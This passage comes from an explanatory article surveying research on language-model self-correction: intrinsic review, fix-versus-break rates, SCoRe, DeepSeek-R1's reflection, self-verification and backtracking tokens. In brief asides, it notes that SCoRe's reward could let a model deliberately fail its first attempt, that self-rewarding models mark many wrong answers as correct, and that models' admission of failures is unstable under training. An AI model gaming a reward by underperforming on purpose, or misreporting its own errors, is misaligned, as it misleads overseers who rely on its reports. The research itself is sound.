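| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

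If the software checks each answer against the correct label and asks the model to review only the wrong ones, review can't lower accuracy. On a multiple-choice test, even a model that picked another option at random after each wrong answer would improve its score. When models reviewed their answers without labels, accuracy almost always fell.

One GSM8K problem asks how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5.00. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When then prompted to review its answer and "find problems", it wrote that it had made a mistake. That wording implies there is a mistake to find, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral prompts. After one review, the GSM8K accuracy of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 43.5% with one prompt and to 58.0% with another. No prompt they tried raised the accuracy of Llama 2 or GPT-4 Turbo.

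### The condition for a gain

A review changes accuracy in two ways. Let $A$ be the share of first answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and $b$ the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-A)f - Ab$$

This is positive only if

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{A}{1-A}$$

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition and points out how steeply the requirement rises with accuracy. The last column of this table assumes that the review makes 2% of right answers wrong.

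| Accuracy before review | $f/b$ must exceed | Fix rate needed if $b$ = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2% |
| 75% | 3 | 6% |
| 94% | 15.7 | 31% |
| 99% | 99 | impossible |

A model with 94% accuracy gets 940 of 1,000 questions right and 60 wrong. If a review changes 2% of the right answers to wrong ones, the model loses about 19 correct answers, so the review has to fix at least 19 of the 60 wrong ones to break even. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this problem especially affects reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

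Reported accuracy alone isn't enough to calculate how often a review fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones. In Huang and colleagues' GSM8K test, GPT-4 had 191 of 200 answers right before the review and 183 after it. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so Reitich calculates that the review broke between 8 and 17 right answers and fixed between zero and nine wrong ones. When the researchers used the correct labels to leave right answers unchanged, GPT-4 reached 195, so it fixed exactly four.

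Some systems ask for a revision only when the model's confidence is low. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) splits the fix rate and the break rate into two factors each. The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that the system flags, multiplied by the share of those that the model repairs. The break rate is the share of right answers that the system flags, multiplied by the share of those that the model spoils. Suppose a system flags 80% of wrong answers and the model repairs half of them, while it flags 5% of right answers and the model spoils 80% of those. The fix rate is then 40% and the break rate 4%, so the review raises accuracy for a model that starts at 75% and lowers it for one that starts at 94%.

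In the Google DeepMind experiment on trivia questions, Gemma 3 27B rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. If it had corrected every wrong answer it rejected and replaced every right answer it rejected with a wrong one, the review would have broken even at an initial accuracy of 94%.

### Unfair comparisons

Review can also appear to help because the first prompt was poor. One task in *Self-Refine* required a text using up to 30 concepts. The original prompt didn't clearly require all of them, but in the feedback step the model looked for missing ones. Huang and colleagues added an instruction to the first prompt to include every concept. GPT-3.5's first answers then covered 81.8% of the concepts, more than the 67.0% that *Self-Refine* reported after review. When the model reviewed these new answers, coverage fell to 75.1%.

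In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found similar problems across the research up to May 2024. Some experiments used correct answers to guide the review. Others gave the model better instructions for the review than for the first answer. In experiments on removing harmful content, for example, the first prompt often didn't ask the model to avoid it. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown, in a fair comparison, that a model without extra training could improve its answers on general tasks by using its own feedback.

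They made an exception for tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to produce. If someone asks for politicians born in New York, the model can check each name with a separate question about where that person was born. It may answer that question correctly even if it wrongly included the person in its list.

A model can also score higher after a review without having corrected its reasoning. This happens when a grading program can't read the first answer because it is in the wrong format, and the model then puts the same answer in the right format. *The Calibration Floor* warns that such format repairs can be mistaken for self-correction in open models with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters.

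### Finding an error and fixing it

A review can fail because the model doesn't find the error or can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from PaLM 2, a Google model, and marked the first mistake in each. In one solution, PaLM 2 dropped the word "hypochlorite" while sorting four words alphabetically.

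Five models then had to give the number of the first incorrect step, or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% of its answers correct. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on four of the five tasks.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake, the researchers gave their software the mistake's true location. The software deleted that step and everything after it, had the model generate a different step, and let it continue from there. For comparison, they repeated this from randomly chosen steps.

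| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Right answers broken, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% |

Restarting from the true location of the mistake helped on every task, so finding the mistake was an obstacle for PaLM 2. But restarting from a random step fixed about half as many answers on most tasks, so part of the benefit came from trying again. The model's input also never included the mistake in this test. The experiment therefore shows that PaLM 2 could often finish a solution correctly when the earlier steps were right, which is easier than repairing a faulty solution included in its input.

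Tyen and colleagues also illustrate the break-even condition. At the rates for the shuffled-objects task, a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%. The break rate is uncertain because each task started with few right answers. The shuffled-objects task had 45, and the software's restart made three of them wrong.

Later work complicates both halves of their title. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate the first error in a student's solution even when they can see a correct solution. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested whether five models could fix their multiple-choice answers when told which were wrong, but not which options were right. Compared with ordinary review, this raised accuracy by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and by 7.4 for GPT-4o, the largest gain. Some of these corrections may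 be luck, because a model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three options would fix about a third of its errors.

### Each model on its own errors

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) compared how well three older models detected their own errors with how well they repaired them. Each model solved the same 500 school mathematics problems and then reviewed only the solutions it had got wrong. In the part of the study that used hints, each model first had to locate its own error.

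| Model | Errors | Detected | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with its own hint | Fixed within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku fixed almost three times as many errors as it detected. A model can correct an answer by solving the problem again, without first detecting the error in the old one.

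Li calls it a paradox that DeepSeek, the most accurate model, fixed the smallest share of its errors. Li attributes this to stronger models making "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make more arithmetic slips. That may be right, but the models were not reviewing the same errors. DeepSeek solved all but 30 problems in its set, so its errors probably came from harder problems. A fair comparison would give all three models the same faulty solutions. With so few errors, DeepSeek's true fix rate could also be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes both other models' results.

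The remaining columns need similar caution. Li writes that hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek fixed eight errors with them and five without. The hints came from the models, and Li doesn't report how often they pointed to the right step. Detection rates are hard to interpret without false-alarm rates, since a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%.

Li didn't measure how many right answers a review would break, but a review lowers accuracy only if it breaks more answers than it fixes. DeepSeek had 470 right answers and fixed five wrong ones without hints, so breaking more than five, about 1% of its right answers, would have lowered its accuracy. GPT-3.5 had 332 right answers and fixed 45 wrong ones, so it could have broken up to 13.6% of its right answers without lowering its accuracy.

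### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

The most favorable recent evidence comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on six benchmarks at a temperature of 0. The models had no access to tools or correct answers during the review.

One benchmark was Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The model receives a formula made of clauses such as "x1 is true or x2 is false" and must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, which the researchers split into open and multiple-choice questions. HLE is a test of expert knowledge. Each cell gives accuracy before and after review, in percent.

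| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

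"Gemini Pro" refers to two models, because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the study and the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE and two of the games.

Stav and colleagues report how many answers each review fixed and broke. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed its answers to 12.75% of all the questions and broke its answers to 13.25%, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. On SAT, Mistral fixed 32.5% and broke 2.1%, a gain of about 30 points. No model broke more than 2.1% on SAT, presumably because checking the clauses of a valid solution turns up no errors.

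A model's score can rise even when its review is careless. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% of the answers right at first, then changed more than three quarters of those to wrong answers, a loss of 8.5 percentage points. Its score still rose by 2.5 points because it had so many wrong answers to change, though the gain was not statistically significant.

The other three benchmarks were word games. Every model scored higher at Hangman after review, though only DeepSeek's gain was statistically significant. At Wordle, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score rose from 0.088 to 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Mistral's stayed near zero. In Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of cases, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

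To see which kinds of task benefit, the researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 23 BBEH tasks on how easy their answers are to check. They then measured how closely the ratings tracked the average gain using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with the gain was 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for how much reasoning a task requires. Scores rose 16.2 points on logic puzzles and fell 4.3 on movie recommendations. There were exceptions, such as bracket matching, which had the highest rating for ease of checking but gained only 3.1 points.

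The SAT gains may also come from differences between the prompts. The review prompt told the models to check the clauses one by one and explained how, while the first prompt only asked them to analyze the formula and give a solution. Stav and colleagues say they made sure the review added no new information about the task. But a checking procedure can help without adding information, and a fairer first prompt would have asked for the same checks before the final answer.

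### Review compared with reasoning first

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This takes only one response, so a review should be more accurate to justify its extra computation. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison in CorrectBench, a benchmark of correction methods. The table shows average accuracy across several models. In RCI, the model critiques its answer and then revises it. In CoVe, the model writes questions that test its answer and uses them to revise it.

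| Method | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 86.5% | 75.1% | 18.6% |
| Chain of thought | 92.0% | 72.6% | 16.5% |
| RCI | 87.0% | 74.9% | 20.0% |
| CoVe | 92.2% | 79.3% | 37.4% |
| Self-Refine | 91.7% | 81.8% | 40.7% |
| Reflexion without tools | 67.6% | 65.0% | 19.3% |

On GSM8K, chain of thought did as well as the best review methods. On MATH, a set of competition problems, CoVe and Self-Refine did better than chain of thought. The large gains on GPQA are harder to trust because the baseline was only 18.6%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing should score 25%. The lower baseline suggests that some first answers failed for reasons such as their format.

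Tie and colleagues also compared token use and accuracy on 150 MATH problems. Direct answers used 791 tokens on average and scored 68.5%. Chain of thought used 1,804 tokens and scored 69.5%, RCI used 1,780 and scored 70.2%, and CoVe used 2,019 and scored 75.0%. CoVe solved about eight more problems than chain of thought. The researchers consider chain of thought a good compromise between accuracy and response time, but the GSM8K results support that view better than the MATH results do.

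They also measured CoVe's fix and break rates with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HotpotQA, CoVe fixed 52.1% of wrong answers and broke 6.7% of right ones. Because 88.3% of Claude's first answers were already right, those rates would raise accuracy by only 0.2 points. On GPQA, CoVe had a lower fix rate (31.6%) and a higher break rate (8.1%), but those rates would raise accuracy by almost 19 points because Claude started at 32.3%.

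### Fresh samples for the same cost

Software could use the computation a review would take to sample several independent answers to the same question and return the most common one, a method called self-consistency. Huang and colleagues compared this with multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. They tested GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where it scored 76.7% with a single answer per question.

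| Number of responses | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Ordinary review did worse still. One round, which takes three responses (the first answer, the critique and the revised answer), lowered the score of a slightly newer GPT-3.5 from 75.9% to 75.1%. Voting on three responses raised the score by almost six points.

Voting works only when separate answers can match. Two good essays will differ, and a SAT formula may have many valid solutions. Stav and colleagues didn't compare review with fresh samples, but we can calculate a rough limit for fresh samples. If Mistral solves 34.6% of the formulas on each attempt, two independent attempts with a perfect checker would solve at most about 57%. Review reached 65.0%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the limits are 94%, 95% and 85%, slightly above what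 review achieved. On SAT, then, review seems to help about as much as a second attempt with a perfect checker, and sometimes more. The review may have used more tokens than a fresh attempt, though, because it went through the clauses one by one.

Reviewing an answer more than once usually adds little. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tested up to five passes and found almost no new information after the first revision. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, ran up to ten rounds on tasks such as removing toxic language. Results typically leveled off after one round on multiple-choice questions and took longer on free text. An answer that has stopped changing can still be wrong, as with trial answers in a reasoning phase.

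### How far the results apply to current models

All the models in these experiments are less capable than the best ones of late 2026. Huang, Tyen, Li and their colleagues used models from 2023 and early 2024, and CorrectBench mainly used models from 2024. Stav and colleagues used newer models, but only Gemini Pro was close to the frontier when Google released it. The tests from the summer of 2026 also include older or small models, such as GPT-4o in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* and the small open models in *The Calibration Floor*.

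Better models have fewer errors to fix, so a review has to be more selective to raise their accuracy. Better models may also review more selectively. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro Preview fixed 25% of its wrong answers and broke 3.5% of its right ones, a ratio of about 7. At its accuracy of 84%, it needed a ratio of 5.25 to break even, so the review raised its accuracy by a point. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed only 0.54 on the same questions and fell just short, at 0.52.

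## Training models to correct errors as they write

Unlike asking for a review, training changes what a model has learned, and it can make the model more likely to retract a mistake right after writing it. But ordinary training text has few examples of such retractions. People who notice a wrong line while writing an article usually delete it, so the published version contains neither the error nor its correction. The example answers that developers use to train chat models are also polished, and Tsui found that they rarely contain words such as "Wait".

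### Leaving the mistakes in

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the effect of including mistakes and their corrections in the training text. They trained models from scratch on word problems generated by a program, such as working out how many backpacks a school has from a list of statements about its studios. The arithmetic was easy, but it was hard to find an order in which to compute the quantities. The models' most common mistake was to start computing a quantity before they had the values it depends on.

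To create "retry data", the program added mistakes of this kind to correct solutions. Before each correct step, with a set probability, it inserted the name of a quantity that the solver couldn't compute yet, followed by a special token meaning "go back". Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so a higher rate of mistakes meant fewer training problems. The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and this table gives accuracy on problems that needed 23.

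| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error-free solutions | 78% |
| Retry data from the start, 20% chance of a mistake | 92% |
| Retry data from the start, 50% chance of a mistake | 94% |
| Error-free solutions, then light fine-tuning on retry data | 63% to 79% |
| Error-free solutions, then full training on retry data | 88% |

Training on mistakes and their corrections did not teach the model to make mistakes often. With a 20% chance of a mistake in the training data, the trained model went back to correct itself fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. The correct step still came next 80% of the time in that data, so it remained the most probable. Excluding the mistakes from the training penalty made little difference.

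Light fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, barely helped and sometimes did harm. Full training on retry data worked, but used as many tokens as the original training. Ye and colleagues conclude that developers should include corrections in pretraining, because correcting errors is a different skill from solving problems without making any.

That advice may be too strong for ordinary models. The models in this experiment were trained on no corrections before fine-tuning, whereas ordinary models train on web text, which contains some. Tsui also reduced an ordinary chat model's blind spot by fine-tuning the model on 5,306 examples. Still, detecting an error and correcting it seem to be separate skills. When software used a probe to discard suspect steps and sample new ones, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. The open models that Theron tested solved fewer than 40%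 of problems even when told where the error was.

Real mistakes with reliable corrections are hard to collect, so the researchers also tried fake ones. They copied the name of a quantity from a later step into an earlier position and added the "go back" token after it. Accuracy was 91% with a 20% chance of a fake mistake, nearly as high as with real mistakes, but it fell to 61% with a 50% chance, well below the accuracy from error-free training.

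### Why examples of correction can fail

The mistakes used in training can also come from the model itself. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt competition mathematics problems twice, telling it before the second attempt that there might be an error in the first. They compared several ways of training the model on its own attempts, including their method, SCoRe. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

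| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections, plus pairs of right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
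| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A model trained only on successful corrections gets no examples of when to leave a correct answer alone. Adding pairs in which both answers are right provides those examples, but in one case the model then stopped correcting anything, which Kumar and colleagues call collapse. Even without those pairs, the fine-tuned models often made only trivial edits or none.

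The other problem is that the examples contain the original model's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old attempts and worse at correcting its own new ones.

### How SCoRe works

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model keeps producing new attempts during training, and the procedure makes the rewarded ones more probable. It doesn't prevent collapse, because a model can earn full reward on the training problems by answering correctly and then repeating that answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to this in the researchers' tests.

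SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first stage, only the model's second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The first attempts keep their usual mistakes, so the model has to learn to improve on them.

In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the second also earns a bonus:

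$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the two attempts, and $\alpha$ is a positive number, ideally above 1. If $\alpha$ is 2, the totals are:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

Changing a right answer to a wrong one now receives the lowest total reward. Failing first and then succeeding receives more than being right twice, so the model could gain by getting its first attempt wrong. The results give little sign that it did this. Its first attempts became more accurate in mathematics, and in programming their accuracy fell only from 53.7% to 52.4%, about two problems out of 164.

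Before training with SCoRe, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between attempts. After training, it rose by 4.4 points, a difference of 15.6. Of that difference, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones, so SCoRe mostly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. In programming, a different Gemini model trained with SCoRe revised its code without seeing any test results, and its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts.

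A second attempt is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy enough to warrant the extra computation. In mathematics, reinforcement learning on single attempts reached 61.8% accuracy, and SCoRe's two attempts scored 2.6 points higher. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote added 7.4 points to accuracy. When the 32 solutions were instead 16 first attempts and a correction of each, the gain was 10.5 points.

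SCoRe is now mainly of historical interest. The Gemini models it used are long out of date, and the researchers trained them to make only one round of correction, in response to an instruction. *S²R* (2025) extended the approach by training models to choose between solving, verifying and ending. Later work trained models to make corrections within the solution itself. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), for example, trains models to backtrack, using examples from their own searches for a solution.

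### A model that decides whether its answer is right

In SCoRe, the model always makes a second attempt, even if the first was right. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, trained a model to mark its own answer as correct or wrong. The model stops generating if it writes "correct"; otherwise, it tries again and marks the new answer.

The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rarely did all this unprompted, so the researchers collected the parts separately. They sampled 50 solutions per problem, asked for eight assessments of each, and kept an assessment that agreed with the known answer. For wrong solutions, they asked for corrections and kept the successful ones. They also told the model that some right solutions were wrong, and kept its response when it reached the right answer again. They combined these pieces into 32,000 training examples.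 They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for a right final answer.

| Test | First answer | Final answer | Ordinary reinforcement learning, one answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 79.4% | 98.6% | 47.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 41.0% | 43.4% | 39.5% | 97.8% | 39.3% |
| Minerva Math | 34.0% | 38.4% | 33.1% | 94.2% | 32.4% |

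The model rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one because it rarely marked a right answer as incorrect. But it also marked more than half of its wrong answers as correct. On Minerva Math, roughly 45% of all responses would therefore end with a wrong first answer that the model had accepted.

Reinforcement learning didn't make the model better at rejecting its wrong answers. Before it, the model rejected 47.7%, 45.9% and 36.1% of them on the three tests, slightly more than afterwards. This may be because the model is rewarded for marking a wrong answer as wrong only if it then corrects the answer. If the correction fails, it gets no reward, just as if it had marked the wrong answer as correct.

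Rewarding honesty separately might help, but *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that models' disclosure of their own failures is unstable under reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Reasoning models learned to check their work without a bonus for correction. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model with no worked examples of reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. Each earned a reward for a right final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The training then compared each response with the rest of its group:

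$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and four have the right answer. Those four each get an advantage $A_i$ of about 1.73, and the other twelve each get about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the four correct responses and lowers the probability of those in the other twelve. If a correct response contains a mistake, the word "wait" and a second calculation, all of it becomes more probable, including the mistake. If responses with checks in them end in right answers more often, the model will learn to check more often, even though nothing rewards checking directly.

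R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew much longer, and it used reflective words five to seven times as often. "Wait" became much more common after about 8,000 training steps, which DeepSeek calls an "aha moment". At almost the same point, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a response to 65,536 tokens, so the higher limit may account for some of the change.

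The released R1 is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning produces reflection by itself. DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples that people and another model had rewritten in a conversational style, favoring reasoning that included reflection and verification. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the vivid style "primarily reflect[s] DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

### Whether the habit was already there

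Xiong and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning created the habit of self-correction, even in R1-Zero. In their preliminary experiments, and in other groups' attempts to reproduce R1 with Qwen models, the base model already corrected itself occasionally, and reinforcement learning didn't reliably increase how often it did. Llama models given the same training didn't show similar gains in mathematics. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the successful models' pretraining data contained corrections, but the companies haven't released that data.

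More recent measurements also suggest that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens an existing ability. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), a model recovered from errors in its reasoning 8.8% of the time before reinforcement learning. Training raised its single-attempt accuracy on 250 difficult problems, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by only 0.4 points. So before training, it could already occasionally solve nearly all the problems it could solve afterward.

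Longer answers don't explain the whole improvement. When the researchers steered the original model towards writing more, its recovery rate rose to 17.9%, then fell to 7.3% when they steered harder. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy on a separate set of problems was 15.5 points higher than the best result from steering.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on school mathematics solutions with errors in them lowered its accuracy. Reinforcement learning then brought accuracy back to nearly the level reached with clean solutions, even when every solution had been corrupt. The model had presumably kept its ability to reason through the problems after the fine-tuning.

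Making a rare habit more common can still matter in practice. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave two versions of a model the same 191 partial records, each containing a failed tool call. The original version corrected the call in its next action 27.2% of the time, and the version trained with reinforcement learning did so 41.4% of the time. Both versions could see that the call had failed, so the test measures how well they repair errors more than how well they notice them.

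### What "wait" is worth

Training can make a model say it was wrong more often without making its corrections more successful. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) compares two models on the 2024 AIME. Both often wrote "let me verify", but the one trained to recover from mistakes wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the other. These counts don't show how often the models had actually been wrong or whether they then got the answer right, though the paper treats the higher count as a sign of better recovery.

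d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in more than a million responses, mostly from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4o labeled a response if it contained a phrase such as "wait" and then took a different approach. Only 6.31% did. In the small Qwen model, responses with a change of strategy were right 2.57% of the time, and the others 16.44%.

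Those two figures exaggerate the difference, because changes of strategy were most common in sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics, the gap was 18 percentage points, and it shrank to about 8 when the researchers compared responses to the same problem. A model may change strategy because its attempt is already going badly, so even that gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm. Changes of strategy became neither more frequent nor more useful during training. But this training raised mathematics accuracy only from 31% to 35%, so the result is weak evidence about a model that improved as much as R1-Zero.

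The researchers also had the model answer a second time after a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Based on the counts behind this gain, the model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, a model whose first answers were right more than about half the time would lose accuracy.

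Larger reasoning models change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but they also correct few wrong answers. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found every point where eight open models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, reached a possible answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of the reasoning between consecutive answers left the answer unchanged or replaced a right answer with an equivalent one. For most models, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

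These figures understate how much the models correct. Many first answers were right, so the reasoning after them had no wrong answer to fix. The method also misses any error that a model fixes before reaching its first answer, which may be where backtracking is most useful.

*REIN* (2026) trains a model to reflect on a draft and to withhold answers it can't rely on. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong (0.9%). At those rates, it would raise accuracy for any model that starts below about 92%. Another 262 outputs gave no substantive answer, mostly after wrong or unreliable drafts. Averages can hide large differences between responses. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), rounds of reflection on the 2025 AIME greatly improved the chance of success for some responses and left others unchanged or worse.

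Reflection in the training data may help mainly by improving a model's first answer, rather than by teaching it to correct errors. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on worked solutions, which they cut off after the first possible answer in one training set, the second in another, and so on up to the sixth. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered only half as many problems as the one with the least. Models trained on it were still about 4 points more accurate. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for 0.3. The researchers suspect that the longer solutions helped because they show several routes to the same answer.

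## Generators that can delete or rewrite tokens

Some systems delete a mistake from the text instead of writing a correction after it.

Suppose the toy model had a backspace token that deletes the token before it. After "five", the model would choose backspace with probability 0.25, the probability it now gives "no". The software would then remove "five", and the model would start again from an empty output. The user would get "four" instead of "five no four". But "five" would still be the final answer about 8% of the time, because the model usually ends its output after "five".

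Deletion also removes any trace of the mistake, so the network receives the same prefix as before and again gives "five" a probability of 0.11. Under greedy decoding this can cause an endless loop, since a model that deletes its most probable token will pick it again at the next step.

### Backspace and reset tokens

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) trained Llama-2-7B to use a backspace token. The training text occasionally included a randomly inserted token followed by a backspace. The paper also changed the training penalty to cover text the model had generated as well as text from the dataset.

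The trained model did better than an ordinarily fine-tuned model on arithmetic in unusual number bases. In four examples, the researchers put wrong digits at the start of the solution. The model deleted digits in all four but got only two final answers right. On a measure of similarity to human text, where 1 is best, the full method scored 0.91 and ordinary training scored 0.85. Training with backspace but without the new penalty scored 0.84, so the ability to delete doesn't explain the gain by itself.

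A reset token marks the whole response so far for removal. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to produce one after starting a harmful answer. The harmful text stays in the prefix while the model writes a new answer, and the software removes it only from the version the user receives. The new answer can therefore depend on the failed attempt, which is impossible after a backspace.

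On 1,033 prompts from safety tests, the share of unsafe responses fell from 5.3% to 1.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 10.6% to 6.1% for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Training on examples of resets alone had little effect, because Llama then used the reset token in only 0.2% of responses. After preference training, it used the token in 49.9% of responses, far more often than the ordinary model gave an unsafe answer. The researchers acknowledge that some resets discarded safe text.

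A full reset discards a long answer even if only one sentence is harmful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) instead has the model go back only as far as the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model produces one token for the type of violation and another for how far to go back.

### Returning to an earlier step

Software outside the model can also delete tokens. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes Thought-ICS, a method in which the model writes its solution one step at a time. If a check rejects the answer, the model names the first faulty step. The software deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from what remains. Tyen and colleagues had tested similar restarts, but they supplied the true location of the mistake.

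Across eight open models, Thought-ICS scored about 20 to 40 percentage points higher than ordinary chain of thought, but with an oracle that used the correct answers to decide which solutions were wrong. As in Huang and colleagues' tests with labels, this prevents right answers from being changed and gives credit for lucky guesses. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 20% to 63% on the multiple-choice test GPQA, but only from 7% to 12% on AIME problems, where the answer is a number.

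The results for GPT-OSS-120B, averaged here over five tests, show where its gain came from:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
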